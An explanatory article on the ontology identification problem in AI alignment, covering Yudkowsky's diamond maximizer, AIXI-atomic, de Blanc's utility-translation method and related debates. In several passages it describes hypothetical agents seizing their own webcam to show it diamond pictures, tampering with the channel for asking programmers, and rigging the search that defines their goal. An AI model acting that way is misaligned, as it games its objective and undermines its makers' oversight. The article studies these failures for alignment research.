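# The ontology identification problem: specifying a goal in an AI's own model of the world

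## The diamond example and its two unknowns

The ontology identification problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The problem is how to specify a goal about the outside world in terms of the model of that world the AI uses to plan. If the AI learned this model itself, its makers did not choose the model's concepts and may not understand them. Someone who wants the AI to make diamonds or protect people has to connect "diamond" or "person" to something in the model without knowing what that something looks like. The connection also has to hold when the AI learns more and changes how its model describes the world.

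A world-model is an agent's internal representation of its environment, which the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. The ontology of a world-model comprises the kinds of things that exist according to the model, such as atoms, fields or people. Philosophers use "ontology" for the study of what exists, but computer scientists, as Pärnpuu explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), use it for the way a particular system represents reality. A utility function assigns a number to each possible state or history of the world, and the agent tries to make that number large. Because the agent cannot observe the future, it evaluates an action by applying its utility function to the future that its world-model predicts. A utility function that counts diamonds is therefore useless without a way to identify diamonds in the model.

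Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set the problem out around 2015 in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital. Arbital was a wiki for intuitive explanations that ended in 2017, and the discussion forum LessWrong took over its public pages in February 2025. The page has no byline, but an Arbital index lists Yudkowsky as its editor, and Pärnpuu, who consulted it on 2 February 2016, presumed he was the author. Its two companions are a technical tutorial, now on LessWrong, and a page about the example all three use, a machine that makes diamonds.

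### Why diamonds

A diamond maximizer is a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to create as much diamond as possible. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) defined the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, with each atom's time measured along its own path through spacetime, as relativity requires.

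The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment, and it uses diamond because diamond seems to have a crisp definition. Human values do not, so an AI told to make people happy might fail only because its makers had described happiness badly. It might, for instance, fill the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. A ​diamond maximizer's failure could not be explained that way. Yudkowsky also gives the agent unlimited computing power, so efficiency is not a concern. If nobody can write down a diamond maximizer even under these assumptions, the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason alignment is hard. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the page that diamonds made a good example to have at hand, but he doubted that the problem was much easier than the real one.

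A diamond maximizer running on a physical computer would face many other problems. It would have to preserve its goal while rewriting its own code, and understand that an anvil dropped on its computer would stop it from carrying out its plans. It might also meet other agents able to predict its decisions. Yudkowsky therefore simplifies the example further, to an "unreflective" diamond maximizer. This version runs on a Cartesian hypercomputer, a machine with unlimited computing power that is separate from the world and exchanges only inputs and outputs with it, and it meets no other agents like itself. The main remaining problem is plausibly ontology identification.

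The definition at first required carbon atoms with exactly *three* carbon neighbours, which is the arrangement in graphite. A reader, Malcolm Ocean, posted a picture of diamond's molecular structure and asked whether the number should be four. The reply preserved on Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* reads "Yep. Fixed, thanks." The edit history on LessWrong shows the same correction to the main page. An agent that took the first wording literally would have filled the universe with graphite and given the interior of every diamond a score of zero.

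The corrected wording still covers things that a jeweller would not call diamond. Hexagonal diamond, a rare form of carbon also known as lonsdaleite, stacks its atoms differently from ordinary diamond, but all of it counts because each carbon atom still has four carbon neighbours. So does any other solid with that local arrangement, crystalline or not. Even neopentane, a gas at room temperature, counts in part. Its molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, each of which carries three hydrogen atoms, so only the central atom has the four carbon neighbours needed to count as diamond.

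Yudkowsky requires only that the definition not have its *maximum* at something people would not regard as diamond, which is a weaker requirement than a perfect dictionary definition. Neopentane is not a problem under this requirement, because only one in five of its carbon atoms counts, while nearly all of those in a large diamond do, except at the surface. An agent with a fixed stock of carbon therefore gets about five times as much utility from making diamond and has no reason to make neopentane. Hexagonal diamond scores the same as ordinary diamond atom for atom, so the agent would be indifferent between the two. Whether that matters depends on what the person who asked for diamonds had in mind.

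### Unknown territory, unknown map

Even if the definition is good enough, it mentions protons, which physicists explain in terms of quarks, and something else may underlie quarks. The programmers may not know the fundamental ontology of their universe, and so may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. Yudkowsky calls this difficulty *unknown substrate*.

The other difficulty, *unknown representation*, would remain even if physics were complete. Programmers might know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find one inside the agent's world-model. The tutorial on LessWrong gives the example of a programmer who looks into the AI's memory and sees ones and zeroes, recognizing only the webcam pixels. The programmer shows the webcam graphite, carbon nanotubes and a diamond, and notes which parts of the memory become active each time. Then the AI revises its internal format to save computation,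 and the programmer has to start again.

In the tutorial's terms, unknown substrate is the problem of binding a goal to an unknown territory, and unknown representation is the problem of binding it to an unknown map. Either problem can occur without the other. A team with a complete physics but an illegible AI has only the map problem, while a team whose physics is outdated has only the territory problem if its AI is perfectly legible. Yudkowsky expects the map problem to arise first in practice, since an AI is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics. The tutorial nevertheless begins with the territory problem, because it is easier to state formally and raises many of the same issues.

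### Why AIXI cannot count diamonds

To show where the problem arises, Yudkowsky tries to design the machine, starting from AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every computable explanation of its sense data and could never run on a real computer. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere in physics exercises, unrealistic but necessary to picture before anything more complicated.

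AIXI's explanations are Turing machines, that is, programs in the simplest general model of a computer. Each one takes a possible action and predicts what AIXI will sense next and what reward signal it will receive. Shorter programs start out more probable. In the usual scheme, each extra bit of length halves a program's starting probability, so a program ten bits longer than another starts about a thousand times less probable. AIXI then compares the predictions with the data and shifts probability towards the programs that predicted well. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will keep learning and choosing in the same way. The finite variant AIXI-tl, as Yudkowsky describes it on Arbital, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*.

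If the goal is diamonds in the outside world instead of reward, the agent has to take the programs that have best predicted its senses and work out how much diamond would result from each action. Those programs presumably contain some representation of the environment, but the programmers know the meaning of only each program's input and output. The input stands for an action, and a certain stream of output bits stands for the webcam's next readings, because those bits have to match the data the webcam sends. The computation in between can take any format. One successful program might track individual molecules, and another might track solid objects and never represent an atom. No general rule converts an arbitrary program's working memory into a number of diamonds, and more computing power does not supply one, because nobody has specified what to compute.

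Yudkowsky illustrates the size of the gap with an extreme case. One of the programs might predict the webcam input by simulating a large universe, finding a superintelligent civilization that evolves in it, and inducing that civilization to forecast AIXI's next bits. To measure the amount of diamond, a utility function would have to decode that universe, locate the civilization, decode its thoughts and find its concept of diamond, if it had one. Even then, this would work only if the civilization had worked out how much diamond there was around AIXI. The example is outlandish, but AIXI's hypotheses include it, so a rule meant for arbitrary programs would have to handle it.

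If the programmers used the part they do understand and rewarded the agent for seeing diamonds, its best plan would be to build a device that seizes control of the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. This would perfectly satisfy the utility function without any actual diamonds. As de Blanc (2011) observes, goals defined over sense data alone have the advantage of staying well defined however the agent's ontology changes. But such goals concern only the signal from the webcam, and the programmers wanted a goal about the world.

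### AIXI-atomic

If arbitrary programs are illegible, the obvious remedy is to allow only legible ones. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know atomic physics but have never heard of the nucleus. Their AI's world-model represents each atom as a token with a number for its type, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so a carbon atom inside a diamond appears as a 6 followed by a list of exactly four other 6s.

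The utility function is now easy to write. It goes through all the tokens and adds one for each 6 whose list contains four 6s and nothing else. A carbon atom in graphite, with three 6s on its list, adds nothing. Neither does the carbon in methane, whose four neighbours are all hydrogen.

AIXI-atomic is a version of AIXI-tl that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms as hypotheses, rather than arbitrary programs. The LessWrong tutorial allows each universe up to 10^100 particles, far more than the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe, spread over up to 10^50 light-years. Yudkowsky adds two patches to make the thought experiment work. First, classical physics was already known to make some false predictions, such as that a hot object radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so the simulation rules include whatever ad hoc corrections reproduce everything the programmers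 have observed. Second, a simulation of atoms doesn't specify where the agent is, so each simulated universe contains a single hypercomputer, and a fixed rule translates the simulated light falling on its webcam into predicted webcam data.

The agent then works much as AIXI does. It gives each atomic universe a starting probability and adjusts it as real webcam data come in. To judge an action, it runs every universe forward with that action performed, applies the counting rule to the result, and averages the counts, weighted by each universe's probability. For longer plans, it assumes that its future self will keep updating and maximizing in the same way. It outputs the action with the highest expected count over some finite horizon.

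Both unknowns seem to be gone, because the programmers chose the agent's model of the world and believe they know what the world is actually like. Yudkowsky then places the agent in our universe, running on a hypercomputer added for the thought experiment, and lets it discover the results of nuclear and quantum experiments.

Chemists who learned that carbon atoms have nuclei went on calling them carbon atoms. Common sense suggests that the agent should likewise move to a nuclear model and read "carbon" in its utility function as "nucleus with six protons", a step that Yudkowsky calls utility rebinding. AIXI-atomic was not given that step, and it cannot even adopt the nuclear model, because it can only consider universes made of classical atoms. According to the tutorial, its simplest explanation for the new data will "probably" be an enormous computer built of classical atoms that simulates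 quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam.

That sounds mad, but it follows from the agent's preference for hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The agent could keep its old picture of the world and add each anomalous reading as an exception, but then the hypothesis would grow longer with every experiment. The description of a giant computer running the laws of quantum mechanics may be long, but its length is fixed, and it predicts all the later readings without any additions. Once the list of exceptions is longer than that description, the agent favors the computer hypothesis.

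On the winning hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are patterns in a computer's memory. They contain no tokens of type 6, so the agent gives them no value. It tries instead to make more diamonds in the outer universe where the computer supposedly stands. Yudkowsky says only that the resulting behaviour is not obvious, which is fair, because the patched-up picture of ordinary atoms keeps some small probability. In that picture, the tokens of type 6 still lie roughly where the real carbon is. If the agent's actions affect the diamond count there far more than in the outer universe, it might still try to make real diamonds. But the example does show that nothing in the design directs the agent towards the diamonds its makers meant.

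### Zero probability and constant utility

The tutorial's second design no longer forbids the right hypothesis. The agent can believe in universes made of quarks, but it keeps its handwritten utility function. In those universes, the function searches for tokens of type 6, finds none, and always returns the same number, *c*, which the tutorial sets to 0.

Suppose the evidence has led the agent to assign a probability of 0.999999 to universes made of quarks and 0.000001 to universes made of classical atoms. The agent must choose between two actions. If the universe is made of quarks, action A turns a mountain range into diamond and action B makes no diamond. If the universe is made of classical atoms, B yields one more diamond atom than A.

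| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual diamond, if the universe consists of quarks | a mountain range | none |
| Utility in quark universes (probability 0.999999) | *c* | *c* |
| Utility in atomic universes (probability 0.000001) | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Expected utility | 0.999999*c* + 0.001000 | 0.999999*c* + 0.001001 |

The agent chooses B. The term with *c* is the same in both columns, so it cancels for any value of *c*, and the mountain range is not part of the sum. An agent that gave quark universes no probability would compare 1,000 with 1,001 and also choose B. Its numbers are a million times larger, but multiplying every option by the same positive factor does not change their order. The two agents continue to make the same choices as they learn, because new evidence shifts the relative probabilities of the atomic universes in the same way for both.

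So the two agents behave indistinguishably, even though the first does not believe in our universe and the second does not care about it. Yudkowsky concludes that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of *fundamental* carbon, meaning carbon with no parts. More accurate beliefs do not fix this, because the second agent is almost certain of the correct physics and its decisions still depend entirely on the one-in-a-million chance that this physics is wrong.

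Programmers today could avoid this particular failure by writing quantum fields into the hypotheses instead of atoms. But physicists had worked with quantum fields for less than a century when Yudkowsky wrote, and something may lie beneath them too. On Arbital he therefore asks for a design that does not assume its makers know the final ontology of the universe, or at least for a prominent warning if it does. One approach he sketches is "transparent priors", sets of hypotheses that a utility function can read but that do not commit the agent to one theory of physics.

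## Carrying a goal over when the world-model changes

AIXI-atomic lacked utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a utility function after the world-model changes so that it still tracks the things its makers had in mind. An agent that needs this step and has not yet taken it is in an ontological crisis. The phrase comes from Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In a crisis, the agent's goal may have no clear meaning in the new ontology, and the agent cannot plan towards the goal until it has settled on a meaning.

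Both ideas apply only when there is an old model and a new one. Ontology identification is broader because it also covers an agent's first model. If programmers cannot read that model, they have no correct definition to carry forward, so even a perfect rule for rebinding would not help. But a program that could find diamonds in any model would make a separate rebinding rule unnecessary, because the agent could run the program again after every change.

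### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc imagines an agent that uses a classical model of physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The movement of atoms determines the temperature, so the goal is easy to write down. Then the agent switches to a quantum model that may not refer to atoms. De Blanc wants a systematic rule for turning a utility function for the old model into one for the new model. He suggests that in practice programmers could apply such a rule to a whole family of possible models before switching the agent on, so that it would start with a complete utility function.

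He works the rule out for finite state models. Such a model has a fixed number of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model, O₀, has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model, O₁, has T₁ˣ and A₁. The two models can be compared because they have the same possible actions and sensor readings.

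The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. That direction may look backwards, but the old states are the ones that already have utilities. Given a new state, φ returns a probability for each old state that it might correspond to, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U₀(r)

De Blanc writes this as U∘φ, meaning "first apply φ, then U". The hard part is choosing φ. He wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to an exact match.

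To make "nearly" precise, de Blanc asks how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict what action x will do in the new model, the agent could translate its current state into the old model with φ, look up the effect of x there, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹. (He calls this name fanciful, since φ⁻¹ may not be a true inverse.) These steps, written from right to left as φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should give a result close to T₁ˣ, and the same should hold with the models swapped. The sensor readings should also nearly agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

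He measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If the logarithm has base 2, the unit is bits. A perfect approximation scores 0. If something is certain to happen and the approximation gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit, and if the approximation gives it no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, each of which is a probability distribution. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are the pair that minimizes

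Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's prose because his printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ where it should have A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ where it should have A₁φ⁻¹. The printed products are undefined because the matrix sizes don't match. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns but A₀ has only three rows.

A forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, contains two early criticisms. One reader liked the idea of looking for near-matches between models but found the choice of Kullback–Leibler divergence unexplained, particularly because it is not symmetric (D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ). De Blanc always treats the models' matrices as the truth and the detours as the approximation, which gives the asymmetry a role, and his full sum treats the old and new models alike. But he does not argue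 that this measure is better than others. Another reader thought that upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that the search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature".

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

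No exact translation exists, because crossing the corridor takes three moves in the old model and four in the new one. De Blanc searched for the best approximate translation by hill-climbing, starting from random values and improving them until no small change helped. Different starting points led to different local optima, and he reports the best result of ten runs. Each row below shows how φ translates one new cell, and the cell's utility under two goals. The first goal is de Blanc's. The second, standing in the old second cell, is a variation that uses the same φ.

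| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over as most people would expect, with a utility of 1 for the new right end and 0 for every other cell. De Blanc mentions one other answer that might be defensible at a stretch. Because the corridor is longer than the agent thought, it could stand one step short of the end, which is three steps from the left end, just as the old right end was. But only the fifth cell produces the "right end" reading, so φ matches that cell to the old right end.

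The second cell has no reading of its own, and the goal of standing there carries over less neatly. The new second cell gets 1, and the third gets 0.503. In the old four-cell corridor, "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end" described the same cell, so the original goal did not specify which description mattered. In the new corridor, they describe the second and third cells.

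An agent that can walk to the second cell will still do so. But suppose someone offers it a choice between the third cell for certain and a coin toss between the second cell and one of the ends. The coin toss is worth 0.5 and the third cell 0.503, so the agent takes the third cell. However, because the corridor is symmetrical, the mirror image of de Blanc's solution would score equally well on his criterion. Under that solution the third cell would be worth 0.496, so the agent would prefer the coin toss. The method doesn't determine which solution to use.

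De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but this is accurate only for the cells at the ends, not those in the middle. An agent that starts in the new third cell has only a 0.276 probability of returning there after the round trip. It is more likely to land in the second cell (0.360) or the fourth (0.355).

### How far the method reaches

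De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says it applies only to a certain class of models, and notes that it would take too much computation for large ones. It does not cover continuous models, models whose time steps differ in length, or agents that get new sensors or motors. He also questions his decision to separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. One could instead give the agent a single model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have it generalize to the rest. He hopes others will take up these questions and study how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

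About four years later, Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that there were not yet "any candidate formulas for utility rebinding, period". Taken literally, this is wrong, since U∘φ with de Blanc's criterion is a candidate formula. The claim is more defensible if he meant formulas that would produce common-sense behaviour in an agent like the diamond maximizer. De Blanc's method needs both models as finite tables of states, and nobody has such a table for atomic physics or quantum fields.

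*a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a later forum post about an AI that would learn human values and act on them, uses a translating map between a human's model and the AI's, rather than between an old model and a new one. The AI evaluates a history of the world by translating it, with probabilities, into histories as the human would describe them, and averaging the human's utilities for those histories. The post keeps the two models separate because people act on preferences about the world as they understand it. Someone who makes a mistake because they don't know quantum physics does not thereby show that they prefer the outcome.

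The danger from an imperfect translation depends on how it goes wrong. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 ranking by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk. Armstrong considered an AI least dangerous if it could no longer understand the world at all, though he thought this very unlikely. He rated the danger as low if the crisis scrambled the utility function so badly that the AI's actions could not affect it. That rating holds only if the AI's influence is exactly zero, because otherwise the AI, like AIXI-atomic, might base all its actions on a tiny chance of affecting its utility. Armstrong ranked as worst a utility function that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, since people would find the change hard to detect.

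### Carbon-14, chimpanzees and atoms

The ambiguity about the second cell has counterparts in cases people care about more. An agent that knows only classical atoms has one kind of carbon. When it discovers the nucleus, it finds that carbon atoms differ in their number of neutrons. The most common kind, carbon-12, has six neutrons, and carbon-14 has eight. The two form the same chemical bonds, but carbon-14 is heavier and radioactive. Should a diamond made of carbon-14 count? (Yudkowsky's tutorial calls carbon-14 the second most common isotope. That is carbon-13, which makes up about one percent of natural carbon, while carbon-14 occurs only in traces.)

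Carbon-14 counts under Yudkowsky's definition, which ignores neutrons. But the makers of an agent that predates nuclear physics could not have written that definition, and their older one did not distinguish isotopes. A map like de Blanc's would presumably translate both carbon-14 and ordinary carbon into the old "carbon", because they behave so similarly in chemistry. U∘φ would then give them about the same utility, so the agent would count carbon-14 even though nobody had considered whether it should.

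With carbon this seems like a technicality, but on Arbital, Yudkowsky compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether people should care a lot about chimpanzees. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can treat "person" as an indivisible category until they learn that minds have parts. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and cannot build sentences inside sentences. Even if scientists knew every such fact, they would still have to decide which parts matter. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also decides how much chimpanzees count, perhaps without noticing.

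A rule for rebinding the goal cannot be purely technical. The agent can learn from better physics that carbon-14 exists and how it behaves, but not whether its makers would have wanted it. Yudkowsky suggests that a formal part of the problem might still be separable from these borderline cases. For example, one could ask how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, or how to ensure that the new definition includes *at least* carbon-12. Another question is how the agent could recognize borderline cases and ask about them.

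People sometimes fail at the formal part too. Yudkowsky's example is a person who reads Democritus, the Greek philosopher who held that in reality there are "only atoms and the void", and wonders where that leaves love or free will. Human desires evolved together with certain ways of representing the world, so people are moved directly by a face or a flowering landscape but not by a mental picture of atoms. The troubled reader concludes that no collection of atoms can matter, and hence that nothing does. This resembles AIXI-atomic's indifference to carbon that has parts. Most people who learn chemistry still love their families, so humans must have some way of rebinding, even if nobody can yet write it down.

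### One problem or several

Pärnpuu argues that these cases do not share a single difficulty. He treats "ontology identification problem" as an umbrella term for several problems that need different tools, and argues that researchers should start with the easier ones. He takes no position on whether a general solution exists.

The easiest cases on his account are changes in granularity, or level of detail, that come with a bridge law, which is philosophy of science's term for a law connecting a concept in one theory to a concept in another. The molecular theory of heat is a standard example. If physicists can say what temperature is in terms of moving molecules, an agent with a goal about temperature can switch to the molecular model and keep its goal.

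Carrying a goal over is harder when one concept corresponds to many different things at the lower level. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and the usual example is pain, which humans and chimpanzees can both feel even though their brains differ. Cases of incommensurability, where the concepts of the two theories do not correspond at all, are harder still. Pärnpuu adds a group of problems in which the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. For instance, a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another. Some goals also turn out to have no object, such as finding a sister who does not exist.

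The division helps to explain why a goal about temperature seems more tractable than one about persons. It is less helpful when an AI's makers cannot read its model. A bridge law between temperature and molecular motion does not help programmers who cannot find where the model represents molecules. Some of his cases also stretch the term "ontological crisis". In one, a devout Christian loses her faith and needs a new reason to help the poor. She still knows who the poor are and what would help them. She has lost her justification for the goal, whereas it is no longer clear what the goal of de Blanc's agent refers to.

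### Asking the programmers

An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers. Yudkowsky worries that an instruction to do so relies on the agent's concept of a programmer, which the change in world-model can also break. Suppose the agent's goals describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms. After it discovers quantum physics, the agent might report that "all I can find in this universe are quantum fields", and so be unable to identify the programmers it was supposed to consult.

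The programmers could avoid this by defining a query in terms of sense data, such as a message arriving through a particular channel. But the agent might then have an incentive to tamper with the channel, like the agent that shows pictures of diamonds to its own webcam. To let the agent replace its hardware, the definition has to refer to the programmers themselves instead of one particular webcam, which brings back the original difficulty.

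A commenter under the Arbital page rejected this argument. The serious proposals the commenter knew of defined the desired behaviour in terms of what the AI perceives, rather than picking out programmers by hand in its ontology. Even a formal account of how an AI learns language would have to start from perceptions of a world it does not yet understand. The commenter argued that the AI could relearn what a programmer is under the new physics by the same process it used the first time. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust automatically as its beliefs about physics changed, and would even help guide that change.

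In a follow-up six months and several discussions later, the commenter still considered this a serious concern and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised it. The commenter saw the difficulty as an artefact of the diamond example, because diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. According to the commenter, everyone already agreed that this approach would not work for real goals, and it was almost as obvious that it would not work for diamonds. The commenter added that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when pressed, fell back on a subtler justification that nobody had published.

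The objection seems to answer the worry about programmers. A physicist who learns that colleagues consist of quantum fields can still find them down the corridor, because the physicist never identified them by their atoms. The objection is less convincing for carbon-14. Photographs of diamonds look the same whichever isotope the diamonds contain, so an agent that relearns "diamond" from its old photographs learns nothing about whether carbon-14 should count. Learning from perceptions also doesn't guarantee that the agent will care about actual diamonds more than about convincing images of them. The commenter concedes something close to this last point, agreeing that there seems to be "some real problem" in getting agents to care about things in the real world, but found ontology identification a strange way to describe or attack it.

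The comments on *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* contain a similar disagreement. One participant argued that any credible method for inferring what people want from their behaviour would also deal with ontology identification, so solving that special case separately would add little. The post's author mostly agreed, but thought easy versions could still be useful for machines with concrete physical tasks, and saw few promising ways to work on the larger problem directly. By the end of the exchange, the author had become more interested in approaches that use the AI's predictions without having to interpret its internal representation.

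## Finding the goal inside a learned world-model

Yudkowsky's proposals rely on interpreting the AI's internal representation. On Arbital, he suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a form that programmers can read and writing a program that looks for diamonds in the best hypothesis.

### Transparent priors

A prior is the set of hypotheses an agent starts with and the probability it initially assigns to each. AIXI-tl's prior consists of arbitrary programs, which nobody can read, while AIXI-atomic's is readable but leaves out our universe. A transparent prior would be readable and still contain an explanation for every computable stream of sense data.

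Yudkowsky's example, which he calls unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network. It has variables, arrows showing which variables directly influence others, and rules that turn those influences into probabilities. The same pattern repeats at every time step, with arrows running from one step to the next. Because the arrows represent causes, a utility function can refer to the cause of a picture of a diamond, whereas an arbitrary program has no labelled causes to refer to.

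The weakness of these networks is that they are general enough to imitate any computer with limited memory, using one variable for each bit and letting each bit depend on the bits one step earlier. The best hypothesis might therefore be a network that simulates some other program, which simulates the world. The network's arrows would then describe the workings of a computer, and the diamonds would be as hard to find as before.

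Yudkowsky hopes that a richer language, with objects, causal relations and categories of similar things, would make this less likely. The simplest accurate hypothesis might then already include diamond as one category in a long list that programmers know how to find, though they would still have to work out which entry was diamond.

### Describing carbon by its structure

One way to find an entry in the AI's world-model is to describe what it represents. Yudkowsky imagines a search for objects W, each made of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs, and each joined by shared Xs to four other Ws in a tetrahedral arrangement. A chemist would recognize the Xs as electrons, the Ys and Zs as protons and neutrons, and W as a carbon atom in a diamond. The search would not depend on these names or on the category's number in the model.

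The programmers have to guess how the model would represent carbon. A model that treats a diamond as one solid object contains no Ws, so the search would find nothing, just as the handwritten utility function finds nothing in universes made of quarks. The wording of the description also affects what the search finds. The description above excludes carbon-13 and carbon-14 because they have extra neutrons. A looser one, such as "things bound to four similar things", includes them but also includes silicon, whose crystals have the same structure as diamond.

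Yudkowsky outlines a toy problem for testing such a search. An agent learns a simple dynamic Bayesian network of its environment, and its goal concerns something at least two causal steps away from its sensors. A separate program has to find what the goal refers to in the learned network so that the agent can pursue it. Suppose a hidden switch controls a lamp, the lamp lights a sensor, and the goal is to keep the switch on. If the lamp has always matched the switch, the agent may learn a single variable for both, in which case the program will find no variable for the switch alone.

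In harder versions of the problem, the agent would make discoveries that change the network, or would be unsure which of several networks is correct, each with a different object in the role of the switch. Yudkowsky also wants an analysis showing that the agent has no incentive to interfere with the search, for instance by rearranging the world so that the program picks out something easier to produce.

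### The cause of the picture

Programmers could instead teach the concept by example. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, considers an AI that learns about strawberries from objects a teacher has labelled. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean the object that *caused* the AI's pixels, but the AI might take it to mean the pattern of pixels itself. It might then fool its own webcam, like the agent with the diamond pictures. As a test, Yudkowsky proposes an algorithm that could learn either concept and fool its own senses, but still pursues the real object.

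With a transparent prior, the utility function could refer directly to the cause of the labelled pictures. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light that left the stone, the stone itself, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. Several sets of pictures might narrow these down. Pictures of one stone under different lamps would help rule out the light, and pictures of laboratory-grown diamonds would help rule out the geological pressure. Nobody has shown which pictures and rules would distinguish diamonds from all other white, sparkling things, especially when a powerful agent is looking for the easiest way to satisfy the goal.

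The method has a stranger weakness, which Arbital calls Christiano's hack. An AI advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences would have to consider that they might simulate many AIs in exactly its situation. If it expected enough simulations, it would conclude that it was probably inside one, and that the most probable cause of its pictures was whatever the simulators had chosen.

John David Pressman, who writes about AI alignment, objects that this discussion overlooks a solution found in nature. Animals identify nutrients with tongues and noses that detect substances such as fat chemically. Films and games replace real sights far more easily than synthetic ingredients replace real food. An AI could start with something like a tongue for diamond and learn the rest of the concept around it, because a picture on a screen would not taste right. Pressman considers this design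 incomplete, since an agent rewarded for licking diamonds could lick the same one forever, whereas an animal uses up food by eating it and so can't count it twice.

A chemical sensor would improve the training examples by making them depend on the material as well as its appearance, but a capable agent could still look for ways to fool it. Jewellers' probes that measure how well a stone conducts heat can mistake moissanite, a gem made of silicon carbide, for diamond. Pressman accepts that tongues can be fooled, but argues that a mind can develop values that make it refuse to fool itself, much as people avoid heroin although it would feel good. That may be true of people, but it gives programmers no way to check that the values an AI develops are about diamonds.

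### Ambiguous matches and levels of detail

If a search matches several things, the agent could maximize an average over them, weighted by how likely each is to be the intended one. Yudkowsky thinks it should ask its programmers instead, especially when the best plan depends on which one they meant. Suppose the search matches both carbon and silicon, and each is equally likely to be the intended one. An agent that maximizes the average will make whichever crystal takes fewer resources, and silicon is far more common in the Earth's crust. Asking the programmers would resolve the ambiguity, provided the agent can still identify them. A structural search might help identify them too, by looking for the agents that caused the AI's code.

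The programmers could also inspect the model, but they would have to inspect it again whenever it changed. Inspection is more practical if the AI runs on fixed algorithms and its representation changes slowly or in known ways. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky considers ontology identification one of the problems that developers are more likely to avoid in practice.

His last proposal assumes that a realistic agent could not track every atom, so it would need a multi-level map, which describes the same things at several levels of detail. It would think about an aeroplane's wings when working on aerodynamics, about atoms when doing chemistry and about nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. Programmers could attach the goal to a high-level concept, such as "that sparkly hard stuff", and rely on the map for the details. When the agent discovered the nucleus, the links between levels might lead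 it to replace "carbon atom" with "nucleus with six protons".

They might equally suggest "six protons and six neutrons", so carbon-14 would remain a borderline case. The larger obstacle was that when Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even with unlimited computing power. He suggested starting with two levels and half adders, which are small circuits that add two binary digits. The high level describes the addition, and the low level describes the logic gates, which engineers can combine in different ways to build a half adder. An agent could learn that a circuit uses different gates than it had thought and still believe that the circuit adds. Yudkowsky wanted a general language for such maps, in which the agent could fill in the lower level only where needed and revise both levels as evidence arrived.

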